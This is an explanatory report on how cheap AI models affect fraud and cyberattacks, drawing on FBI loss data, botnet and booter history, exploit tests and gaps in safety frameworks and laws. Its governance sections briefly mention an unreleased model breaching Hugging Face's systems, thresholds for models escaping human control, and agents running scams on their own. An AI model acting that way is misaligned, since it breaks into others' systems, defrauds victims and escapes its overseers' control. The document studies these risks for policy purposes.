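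A phishing email can get a click without leading to a theft. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial in a large organization in which AI-written and human-written emails did about equally well. Of the 684 people who were sent an AI-written email, 87 clicked on the link, but only 35 went on to enter data. If defenses such as a second login code stop most attempts after that, a model that doubles clicks will add much less to losses than the click rates suggest.

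### What victims report losing

The most useful figures on losses come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 in 2024, and the average loss rose by about 7%. Most of the increase in losses therefore came from more people reporting a crime, either because there were more crimes or because more victims knew where to report them.

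According to the FBI, the biggest losses were in investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, at $3 billion. Nobody knows how much of that $3 billion was lost because of AI. AI wrote 14% of the business email compromise messages that a security company caught in April 2025, but the caught messages may not be representative, and the AI-written ones may not bring in as much money as the others. Even if AI-written emails did account for 14% of the losses, or $420 million, the same criminals might have stolen the money with emails they wrote themselves.

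The 2025 report was the first to count AI-linked complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, these complaints referenced AI, and the FBI thinks the true figures could be higher.

The count could well be too low, because victims have no way of knowing that a model wrote the messages that fooled them. They are much more likely to mention AI if they saw a fake video of a celebrity. The count could also be too high for some kinds of fraud. People who lost their savings in a bogus "AI trading" fund might mention AI in their complaints even if the fraudsters never used it. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, so this overcount could be large.

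The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, which is similar to the average for fraud in general. HSToday reports about 453,000 fraud complaints with losses of more than $17.7 billion, or around $39,000 each. The AI-linked average is roughly twice the average for all complaints, but that doesn't show that AI makes fraud more damaging. Many of the other complaints are about things like data breaches and extortion, which often involve smaller payments or none.

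The $893 million in AI-linked losses is also too small to explain the rise in total losses, which was about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, and all of it was new in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of the growth. The rest could include a lot of AI-assisted fraud that victims didn't recognize, or very little.

There is good evidence that models write a growing share of malicious email, but not that they have increased its volume. Reported losses are rising, but the FBI's figures can't show how much of the rise is due to AI. The strongest evidence that AI causes an increase is about how often attacks succeed, and it comes from experiments that measured clicks. To measure the effect on losses, researchers could compare whole populations, as Rose advises, for example by checking whether fraud rose sooner in languages that models could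 write well earlier.

### Too many papers

Writing that takes little effort to produce can also overload an institution, even when nobody commits a crime. arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers, usually before journal review, and its moderators check submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

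A single thin paper does no noticeable harm, and its author may have a good reason for posting it. But each one takes up a moderator's time, and enough of them can create a backlog like the one in the overloaded police unit. Volume alone causes this damage, whereas a spam email that nobody reads does very little harm.

Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, the first month under the limit, to a record 42,152. They might have risen further without it. But if arXiv made no exceptions, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers that month, so a few people posting dozens each cannot have been the main source. A limit on each person does little to reduce the total when thousands of people each submit one or two papers.

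The limit also affects people who didn't cause the problem. A research group that finishes three careful papers in the same month has to hold one back or have a second member submit it. Someone with three thin papers can also avoid the limit by having a colleague submit one.

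## What the spread of cyberattack tools shows

Almost anyone could write a spam email before language models existed, but breaking into a computer took skill. Ready-made attack tools reduced the need for skill long before AI did, and three of them show what can happen when such tools spread. Two were pieces of code that, like the weights of an open model, nobody could recall once they were public. The third was a type of paid service, which police could shut down and payment companies could cut off.

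### Attack code that anyone could copy

Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, mostly ones that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used the resulting network, called a botnet, for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. On September 30, 2016, Mirai's author published the source code on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum. According to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy.

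Level 3, a network company that tracked the Mirai botnet, had identified about 213,000 infected devices before the code was released. Pindrop reported that new botnets built from the published code soon added 280,000 more. The release probably caused much of that growth, because Mirai's author had said that his own botnet was shrinking after the malware made the news, according to SecurityWeek. Three weeks after the release, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that many websites depended on, and Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix had outages.

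Mirai infections peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Rival operators were competing for the same insecure devices, much as phishers compete for the same victims. But the code is still in use. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Mirai operators trying out newly announced software flaws ten years after the code's release.

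Antonakakis and April conclude in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that novice techniques can capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. If so, break-ins that each do little harm, such as a stranger taking control of one camera, can add up to a large attack. Someone who controls 100,000 cameras can take a company offline.

EternalBlue was a far more sophisticated tool. The US National Security Agency developed it to break into Windows computers, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The next month, a program called WannaCry used it to spread by itself and locked people's files for ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. In June, NotPetya also used EternalBlue, in an attack that the White House later said caused $10 billion in damage.

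The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Ordinary criminals used EternalBlue too, often to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but those two capable teams appear to have done most of the damage. So even when many people have access to a tool, a few of them may cause most of the harm. For a tool this powerful, the right test would have been what one capable group could do with it.

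### Attacks for ten dollars a month

A "booter" is a website that carries out denial-of-service attacks for paying customers. The customer needs no technical skill, only an account and a target. Collier and colleagues give $10 to $20 as a typical price for a month of attacks strong enough to disconnect a home user or an unprotected website.

Many customers use booters to get back at other players of online games, and the largest service carried out between 30,000 and 50,000 attacks a day, according to Professional Security. Customers appear to be young, since attacks rise and fall with the school holidays, and many operators are young too. One British operator, convicted at 19, had personally launched 594 attacks, but his service had reportedly launched 1.7 million, so counting only his own attacks would miss almost all the harm.

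Collier and colleagues studied whether police action reduced these attacks. They used decoy machines that attackers unknowingly routed traffic through, and compared the results with running totals that the booters publish about themselves. They then modeled the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019 and looked for periods when it fell well below the trend. They found five, each of which closely followed an event aimed at booters or botnets:

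| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
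| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length. By that measure, the mildest event, HackForums closing its booter section, was also the most effective. The site closed the section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. The booters still worked, but customers had lost the main place to find and discuss them.

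Differences between countries suggest that the police caused at least some of these drops, although researchers who find a drop first and then look for its cause can easily pick the wrong one. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but showed no clear change in Russia. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicized court cases, and the large fall in October 2018 is hard to attribute to the Mirai sentencing alone.

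Britain's National Crime Agency also tried a much cheaper measure. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements telling young people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. In 2017, the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 for attacks on Britain and 5.3 for those on the United States. While the advertisements ran, the British slope fell to about zero and the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on Britain started growing again after August, so the effect may have faded within a few months of the last advertisement.

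Small inconveniences also deterred customers. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal, which closed accounts linked to booters. Only 11% of these customers switched to Bitcoin. The rest evidently didn't care enough to learn how to use it, like the users who stopped asking Grok for images once they had to pay.

Takedowns may work less well now. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that a wave of seizures in December 2022 reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40% for about six weeks, and that another in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

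All these measures relied on something outside the attacker's control, such as a forum, a search engine, a payment company or a website that police could seize. A developer that hosts a model can intervene in a similar way. It cannot do so when someone runs an open-weight model at home, although that person may still need a botnet or a booter to carry out the attack.

### How well cheaper models find and exploit flaws

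XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, evaluated the strongest models in several price ranges between January and July. It tested whether each model could find and exploit flaws that XBOW had previously found in real open-source applications, using the versions that contained those flaws (*The Rise of Affordable Models*, XBOW 2026).

Mid-priced models could mostly complete moderately complex tasks that they had struggled with six months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. GPT-5.5, by then slightly behind the frontier, missed 10% of the flaws, compared with 40% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Mythos was still ahead of the cheaper models, sometimes by a meaningful margin. XBOW compares GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight Chinese model, to a strong closed model from several months before. That lag is similar to those Raschka measured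 for general ability.

A lower price can make up for a lower success rate. Suppose a frontier model finds a usable flaw in 60% of runs at $20 each, and a cheap model finds one in 10% of runs at $1 each. For $20, an attacker could run the cheap model 20 times and have an 88% chance of at least one success. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop that cheaper models can overtake bigger ones in this way when given more time. Half a year earlier they couldn't, because they would get lost on long tasks.

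The calculation assumes that each run is an independent attempt, which is often wrong. More runs won't help much if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests of publicly available models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. On one difficult flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Qwen3 32B, a small open-weight model, had done well on another flaw but classified the code containing this one as safe.

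XBOW's tests may also favor AI, because they include only flaws that XBOW had already found. If its own AI agents found most of them, flaws that AI tends to miss would be rare in the tests. And XBOW sells AI security testing, so it benefits when customers believe that attackers have good AI.

Forescout, another security company, reports a similar improvement. In its 2026 tests, all the models could complete vulnerability research tasks and half could produce working exploits without help. A year earlier, 55% had failed at basic research and 93% at developing exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout's two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, no longer needed complicated prompts, so inexperienced attackers could use them.

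The best independent result comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the institute found the two models comparable, although anyone could use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had restricted Mythos. This is better evidence of how quickly a restricted ability reached the public than of what cheap models can do. Schneier also cites a separate analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more guidance from its user.

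A beginner may not know how to provide that guidance, but someone else could build it into a program once and share it, much as booter operators turned a technical attack into a web page with a payment button.

### What criminals do with AI

Tests show what a model could do for a criminal, but not whether criminals use it that way. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for evidence of such use in more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years.

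They expected AI to change cybercrime in one of two ways. A single person might run an automated "gang in a box" that does the work of a whole criminal group, or beginners might get a chatbot to write attack programs they don't understand. The researchers found little evidence of either. People who could already program used AI to check for errors and look things up, as ordinary programmers do. Beginners found it less useful than the ready-made scripts already in circulation.

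Most cybercriminals don't write their own tools, because they can rent a botnet or buy access to a computer that someone else has hacked. A model that writes attack code therefore offers them something they can already get, just as spammers had templates before chatbots. Newcomers also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't supply.

AI made a difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that models' safeguards and competition among criminals were limiting the growth of new harms. According to the University of Strathclyde, many offenders lacked the skill, time or resources to get much use out of the new tools.

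Other studies are broadly consistent with this. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes AI as a "productivity layer" for routine work and reports that attackers have not taken up fully autonomous hacking as expected. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that buyers on forums where sellers offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok ask one another for help with basic setup. A smaller study, covered in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, examined 163 discussions on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025 and found that criminals were adapting mainstream AI services for their own purposes.

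But researchers who study forum posts could miss the newcomers they are looking for, because a teenager who gets everything he needs from a chatbot has less reason to join a forum. The evidence is also aging quickly. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before XBOW finished testing the cheap models that no longer lost track of long tasks.

One attacker did show what a person with limited skill could achieve. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organization's network and the internet, so an intruder who controls one may be able to get much further into the network. In several cases the attacker did so and targeted the backups victims would need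 to recover from ransomware.

Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. He used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write programs and interpret what he found. He carelessly left his plans and stolen data where the investigators could read them. They concluded that such a large operation would previously have required a bigger and more skilled team.

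However, the campaign got in through login pages that organizations had left open to the internet and protected with only a weak password. It did not use any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker's notes record that he repeatedly failed against better-defended targets and usually moved on to easier ones. The AI services gave him accurate instructions, but he couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan.

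It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this. Ten years earlier, Mirai's operators had used factory passwords to capture hundreds of thousands of devices, so breaking into 600 firewalls with weak passwords was surely possible without AI. Exploring so many different networks afterwards would have been harder, and AI probably did help with that.

A test of single-actor uplift could easily have missed this case. If testers had given someone of his ability one well-protected network to break into, he would have failed with or without the AI. To detect the uplift, they would have had to give him thousands of networks and count how many he got into.

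Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a more capable cybercrime group that used AI at most stages of its break-ins, including troubleshooting. Cisco's researchers think this reduces the expertise such attacks require. But the group already combined several established attack tools, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up existing attackers than that it enables new ones.

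### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people expected the kind of mass attack that had followed the EternalBlue leak. Around October 20, the developers of PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI models' help. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) lists their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

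Attackers quickly tried to exploit PHP2Shell. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some of the attempts came from Mirai and other botnets. Dozens of experts said that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

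For a while, it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks announced successful attacks, then withdrew the claims. The US cybersecurity agency added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26, but Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, notes that the agency also counts failed attempts as exploitation.

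By October 29, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six real break-ins, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another company, Dream, described a campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, most of them on October 23 and 24. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and then concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

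Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group, partly because of the language and tools the group used. Dream also found traces of AI models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Anthropic's coding tool. But the attackers were far from beginners relying on a chatbot. They had written their own version of the exploit for one particular firewall and had to combine it with a second flaw to take full control, which took considerable preparation.

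The danger continued after October, and on November 23 Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw. The feared wave of break-ins had still not arrived by December 3, when Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted.

There are at least two explanations for the small number of break-ins. The flaws may have been hard to use, in which case the models available to ordinary criminals in October were not good enough to turn a known flaw into a reliable attack. Or the alarm may have prevented break-ins, because administrators installed the fixes and some organizations, including Japanese banks, took their websites offline. The early failures favor the first explanation, since millions of attempts had achieved almost nothing before most administrators could have finished patching. Patching probably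 mattered more as the weeks passed.

The contrast with EternalBlue also supports the first explanation. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue as a finished tool that worked reliably on a huge number of similar computers. In October 2026, attackers had a description of the flaws and some unreliable code, which they had to adapt to each kind of target.

### More attackers or faster ones

The evidence so far mostly suggests that AI speeds up people who were already committing crimes. It helps them write messages, run fake accounts and search large numbers of networks for weak passwords. The forum studies found few beginners becoming capable hackers, and the most serious PHP attack came from people who appear to have been capable already.

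The number of attackers could still grow later. Booters attracted teenagers because they sold attacks as a service, so the teenagers never had to learn how the attacks worked. If a cheap model helps one skilled criminal build a similar service for breaking into computers, thousands of customers could use the service without ever using the model. Researchers would count him as an existing attacker who had become more productive, even though his service had created thousands of new ones. One such criminal would be enough, and the forum studies describe only what is typical.

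The test results suggest that this is becoming easier. If half of the models Forescout tested can already produce working exploits alone, the remaining obstacles are unreliability and the need to adapt to each target, which stopped most attackers in October. Both should shrink as models improve, though nobody has measured how fast. Police could look for the change in arrest records. Younger suspects with no history of hacking would be better evidence of a wider pool of attackers than a rise in the number of attacks.

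Defenders gain from the same models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle, a company that uses AI to look for flaws, discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, which is widely used free software. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams of AI agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21, and agents that shared information found 266.

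A volunteer software project or a criminal could afford such research, although CyberScoop says few people could because the larger search used 27 million tokens. At Ergo's price of $3 per million output tokens, that many would cost at most $81, and even at forty times that price they would cost about $3,200. Ergo would presumably find fewer flaws.

One clear advantage for defenders is that a flaw fixed in curl is fixed for everyone who installs the new version. Attackers have a different advantage, since they need only one flaw and can choose the weakest target. A better search for flaws wouldn't have helped the victims of the firewall campaign, whose problem was weak passwords. Fixes also protect only the people who install them. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited two months before WannaCry, which still infected more than 200,000 computers.

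## What current safety frameworks and laws count and leave out

Suppose petty fraud costs a country $2 billion a year, with two million victims losing $1,000 each on average. A developer then distills its flagship model into a small one. The small model can't break into a well-protected network or explain how to grow a virus, and its scam messages are no better than those of older models. But it is free and comes with a popular phone app. Within a year, people using it double petty fraud, adding two million victims and $2 billion in losses.

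Training the small model took 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and cost $8 million in computing. These numbers matter because several laws apply only to models above a certain size. Would any of those laws, or any company's safety framework, have required the developer to withhold the small model or protect it better?

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, and that of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, was published on April 17. Anthropic (2026) describes revisions up to May that refined its weapons threshold, its definition of automated research and its outside review system, but none of them added a threshold for smaller harms.

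OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite follows an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face's systems and the discovery of Astra's hacking abilities. The changes OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not cheap models or small harms.

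The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for all three, which helps explain why the laws have some of the same gaps.

### How large a harm has to be

A severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework or law takes into account. OpenAI's is very high, since a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, to count as severe. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, so the small model's $2 billion is at most 1% of the economic threshold. Even a model that doubled all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would add only $20.9 billion, about a tenth of that minimum. The true worldwide total would be larger, because many victims never report their losses and the FBI's figures are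 mostly American, but it would still take an extraordinary amount of petty fraud to reach the floor.

Anthropic's policy gives no figure, and defines catastrophic risk as the risk of the most severe harms from AI, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The policy also aims to ensure that the benefits of Anthropic's models exceed their costs to the world at large. Taken literally, that aim would mean counting the two million victims, but the policy's thresholds are all for catastrophes.

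In April 2026, Google extended its safety framework to risks that are significant but not severe by adding "tracked capability levels". It set these levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that escape human control, which limits their use for counting smaller harms. It set none for hacking or manipulation, the two areas closest to what the small model does, though it may add more later.

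California's SB 53 sets a much lower floor than OpenAI's older framework. The law covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations in California and Europe, uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI now works with two floors, because the older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

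The small model adds twice as much loss as the California figure, but SB 53 still wouldn't count it.

### Counting one incident or one offender at a time

SB 53 requires the deaths or losses to arise from a single incident. The small model adds two million thefts of $1,000 each, and each theft is a millionth of the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 also counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft. If a man uses a chatbot to write his scam letters, the law doesn't apply because he commits the theft himself. An agent that runs a romance scam from start to finish, like those that Francis and colleagues tested, might qualify because the law includes theft by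 false pretense. But it would have to take more than $1 billion in what a court would regard as one incident. A court might see a single automated campaign that way, but it would be much harder to argue that thousands of unconnected fraudsters had caused one incident.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, defined harm more broadly. It covered at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage of that size from crimes a model committed with limited human oversight, and did not require the damage to come from a single incident. If an agent carried out 500,000 scams worth $1,000 each, a prosecutor could plausibly have added up the losses to reach $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

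The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered damage of at least $1 billion to "rights in money or property" and also had no single-incident requirement. Except in cases involving weapons, harm counted only if the model committed a crime without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

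All three definitions therefore exclude ordinary fraudsters who use a chatbot, however much they steal in total. The single-incident wording matters mainly for fraud that AI agents commit by themselves, and it will matter more if agents take over more of the work.

Anthropic counts by offender instead. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is an almost pure single-actor uplift threshold. If one person ran a million scams, the test would at least consider them together, whereas a court applying SB 53 might treat them as a million separate incidents. But the test would leave out the combined harm from 10,000 unconnected fraudsters, because they aren't a small team and none of them is any closer to causing a catastrophe.

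For more advanced models, Anthropic extends the test to well-funded groups and to teams backed by powerful states, but the test is still whether any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI and Google use looser definitions. OpenAI's floor refers to a total amount of damage and doesn't mention incidents. Google sets its critical levels for weapons and hacking by whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm can be added up across users, as in the formula for summed harm. Either company could therefore count summed harm, if it were large enough, without changing its definition.

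### Whether the harm has to be new

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The small model meets some of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | The small model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A believable path from the model to severe harm | The path to fraud is clear, but not to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly |
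| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible with existing tools | Arguably yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Probably not |

OpenAI explains that an outcome can meet the "net new" criterion because of its scale, its cost or the person who causes it. Fraud is much older than computers, but two million extra frauds by people who could not previously have afforded to commit them would fit that description well.

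OpenAI suggests comparing the outcome with what people could do using the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google likewise measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Under fixed baselines like these, harm from a long series of similar cheap models still counts.

SB 53 has its own novelty requirement. It excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can find substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model. This makes sense for a weapon recipe, which is equally dangerous wherever somebody finds it. It makes less sense for scam letters, because a fraudster who can find examples online still benefits from 1,000 new ones, each written for a different victim.

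The measurability criterion is a more serious problem. Developers can measure before release how much an attempted scam costs with a particular model, as Francis and colleagues did. But they can't find out by testing the model how many users will attempt scams, because that depends on its price, the app it comes with and who uses it.

Sudden disasters meet the last criterion more easily than fraud does. Fraud builds up over months, which gives banks and police time to respond, and victims can sometimes recover their money. But repayment doesn't fully repair the harm to someone who lost her savings to a man she expected to marry, and it does even less for a teenager whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her.

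### What happened to persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger. The 2025 version dropped it, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

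*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that society could not cope with a model at the old framework's highest level of persuasiveness. The post accepts that other teams at OpenAI, or society at large, should handle medium risks, so even this critic wasn't asking the framework to cover the kind of persuasion an ordinary scammer uses.

The change probably made little difference for cheap models. The old framework allowed OpenAI to release a model rated "medium", and the company later dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings because they played no operational role. A model that wrote competent scam letters would have passed under either version.

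OpenAI brought manipulation back into its rules in 2026 because of European requirements. It now lists manipulation among the risks it assesses for legal purposes, with examples such as election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google also has an exploratory critical level for manipulation, for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The small model wouldn't reach that level because it is cheaper and easier to get than its predecessors but no more persuasive.

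### What makes a developer look at a model

Developers assess some models much more closely than others, usually choosing them by capability. Google is the most explicit about this. It deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to a significant or severe harm.

When a model does reach a level, Google considers how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It notes that a small, private release may be much less risky than a large, public one. These questions are worth asking about the small model, which is dangerous because so many people use it, but Google's process would have approved that model before anyone had to ask them.

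Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but not for hacking. A model could therefore greatly increase hacking without crossing any threshold, as long as it didn't contribute to one of the other dangers. Anthropic does examine hacking in practice, and it kept Mythos from the public because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell from the policy when Anthropic would do the same again.

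One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. A model counts as a potential source of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings if it has certain abilities, people rely on it heavily, and they give it access to sensitive assets. So a company can write this kind of threshold, though Anthropic has done so for misalignment and not for misuse.

Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its public models, including small ones. Between reports, Anthropic analyzes a model only if it is significantly more capable, or if it is an internal model that poses greater risks. A large price cut wouldn't lead to an extra report.

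OpenAI also has a rule for models derived from others. If the original was below the "High" threshold, a version that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly. This is sensible for weapons, since a distilled model rarely contains more knowledge of biology than the original. But developers distill models mainly to make them cheaper and faster, and the lower cost and higher speed are what make the small model harmful.

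The exemption has narrowed since April 2025, when OpenAI published this version of the framework and had no models at the "High" level. By August 2026, models including GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Models derived from these don't qualify for the exemption, but small enough versions may still avoid stronger safeguards because they will have lost the dangerous ability.

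### Size and reach in the laws

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. Developers can calculate this easily and estimate it before training begins. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, twenty times the number used to train the small model. Its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

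SB 1047 had the same computing threshold, which Newsom gave as one reason for his veto. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves out these smaller models.

The RAISE Act, as originally passed, covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The small model cost $8 million, so it would have qualified if its flagship did. New York's legislature took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI by regulating some models because they were distilled from frontier models. But fraud committed with the small model still wouldn't have counted, because people commit it themselves.

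The EU AI Act comes closest to counting reach. It sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The small model used half that, but the European Commission can designate models below the threshold using criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the European market because of its reach.

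If the small model were available in Europe, its developer could easily have that many business customers. The Commission would then have a reason to investigate the model regardless of how capable it is.

However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A sub-frontier model by definition falls short of that overall. The Commission could argue that the Act also lets it designate a model with an equivalent impact, but a developer contesting designation would have a good case, and a court might have to decide. Open-weight models also pose a practical problem, since people who download a model and run it themselves may never register with anyone.

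Designation would require the developer to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, but it would not ban the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a way to meet that requirement. The code names four risks that developers should always consider: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It treats the number of users as a factor that can increase risk, and its definition of manipulation includes deception aimed at large populations. One could read that definition as including mass fraud, although OpenAI's examples are all political.

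### How the small model fares

Applied to the invented model, the frameworks and laws give these results:

| Framework or law | Would it require action? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No user or small team gets closer to causing a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | No | The losses are at most 1% of the severity floor |
| Google | No | The model reaches no capability level |
| SB 53 | No | Too little computing, and no single large incident |
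| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Too little computing, and people commit the fraud |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | No | People commit the fraud |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | The Commission could designate the model because of its reach |

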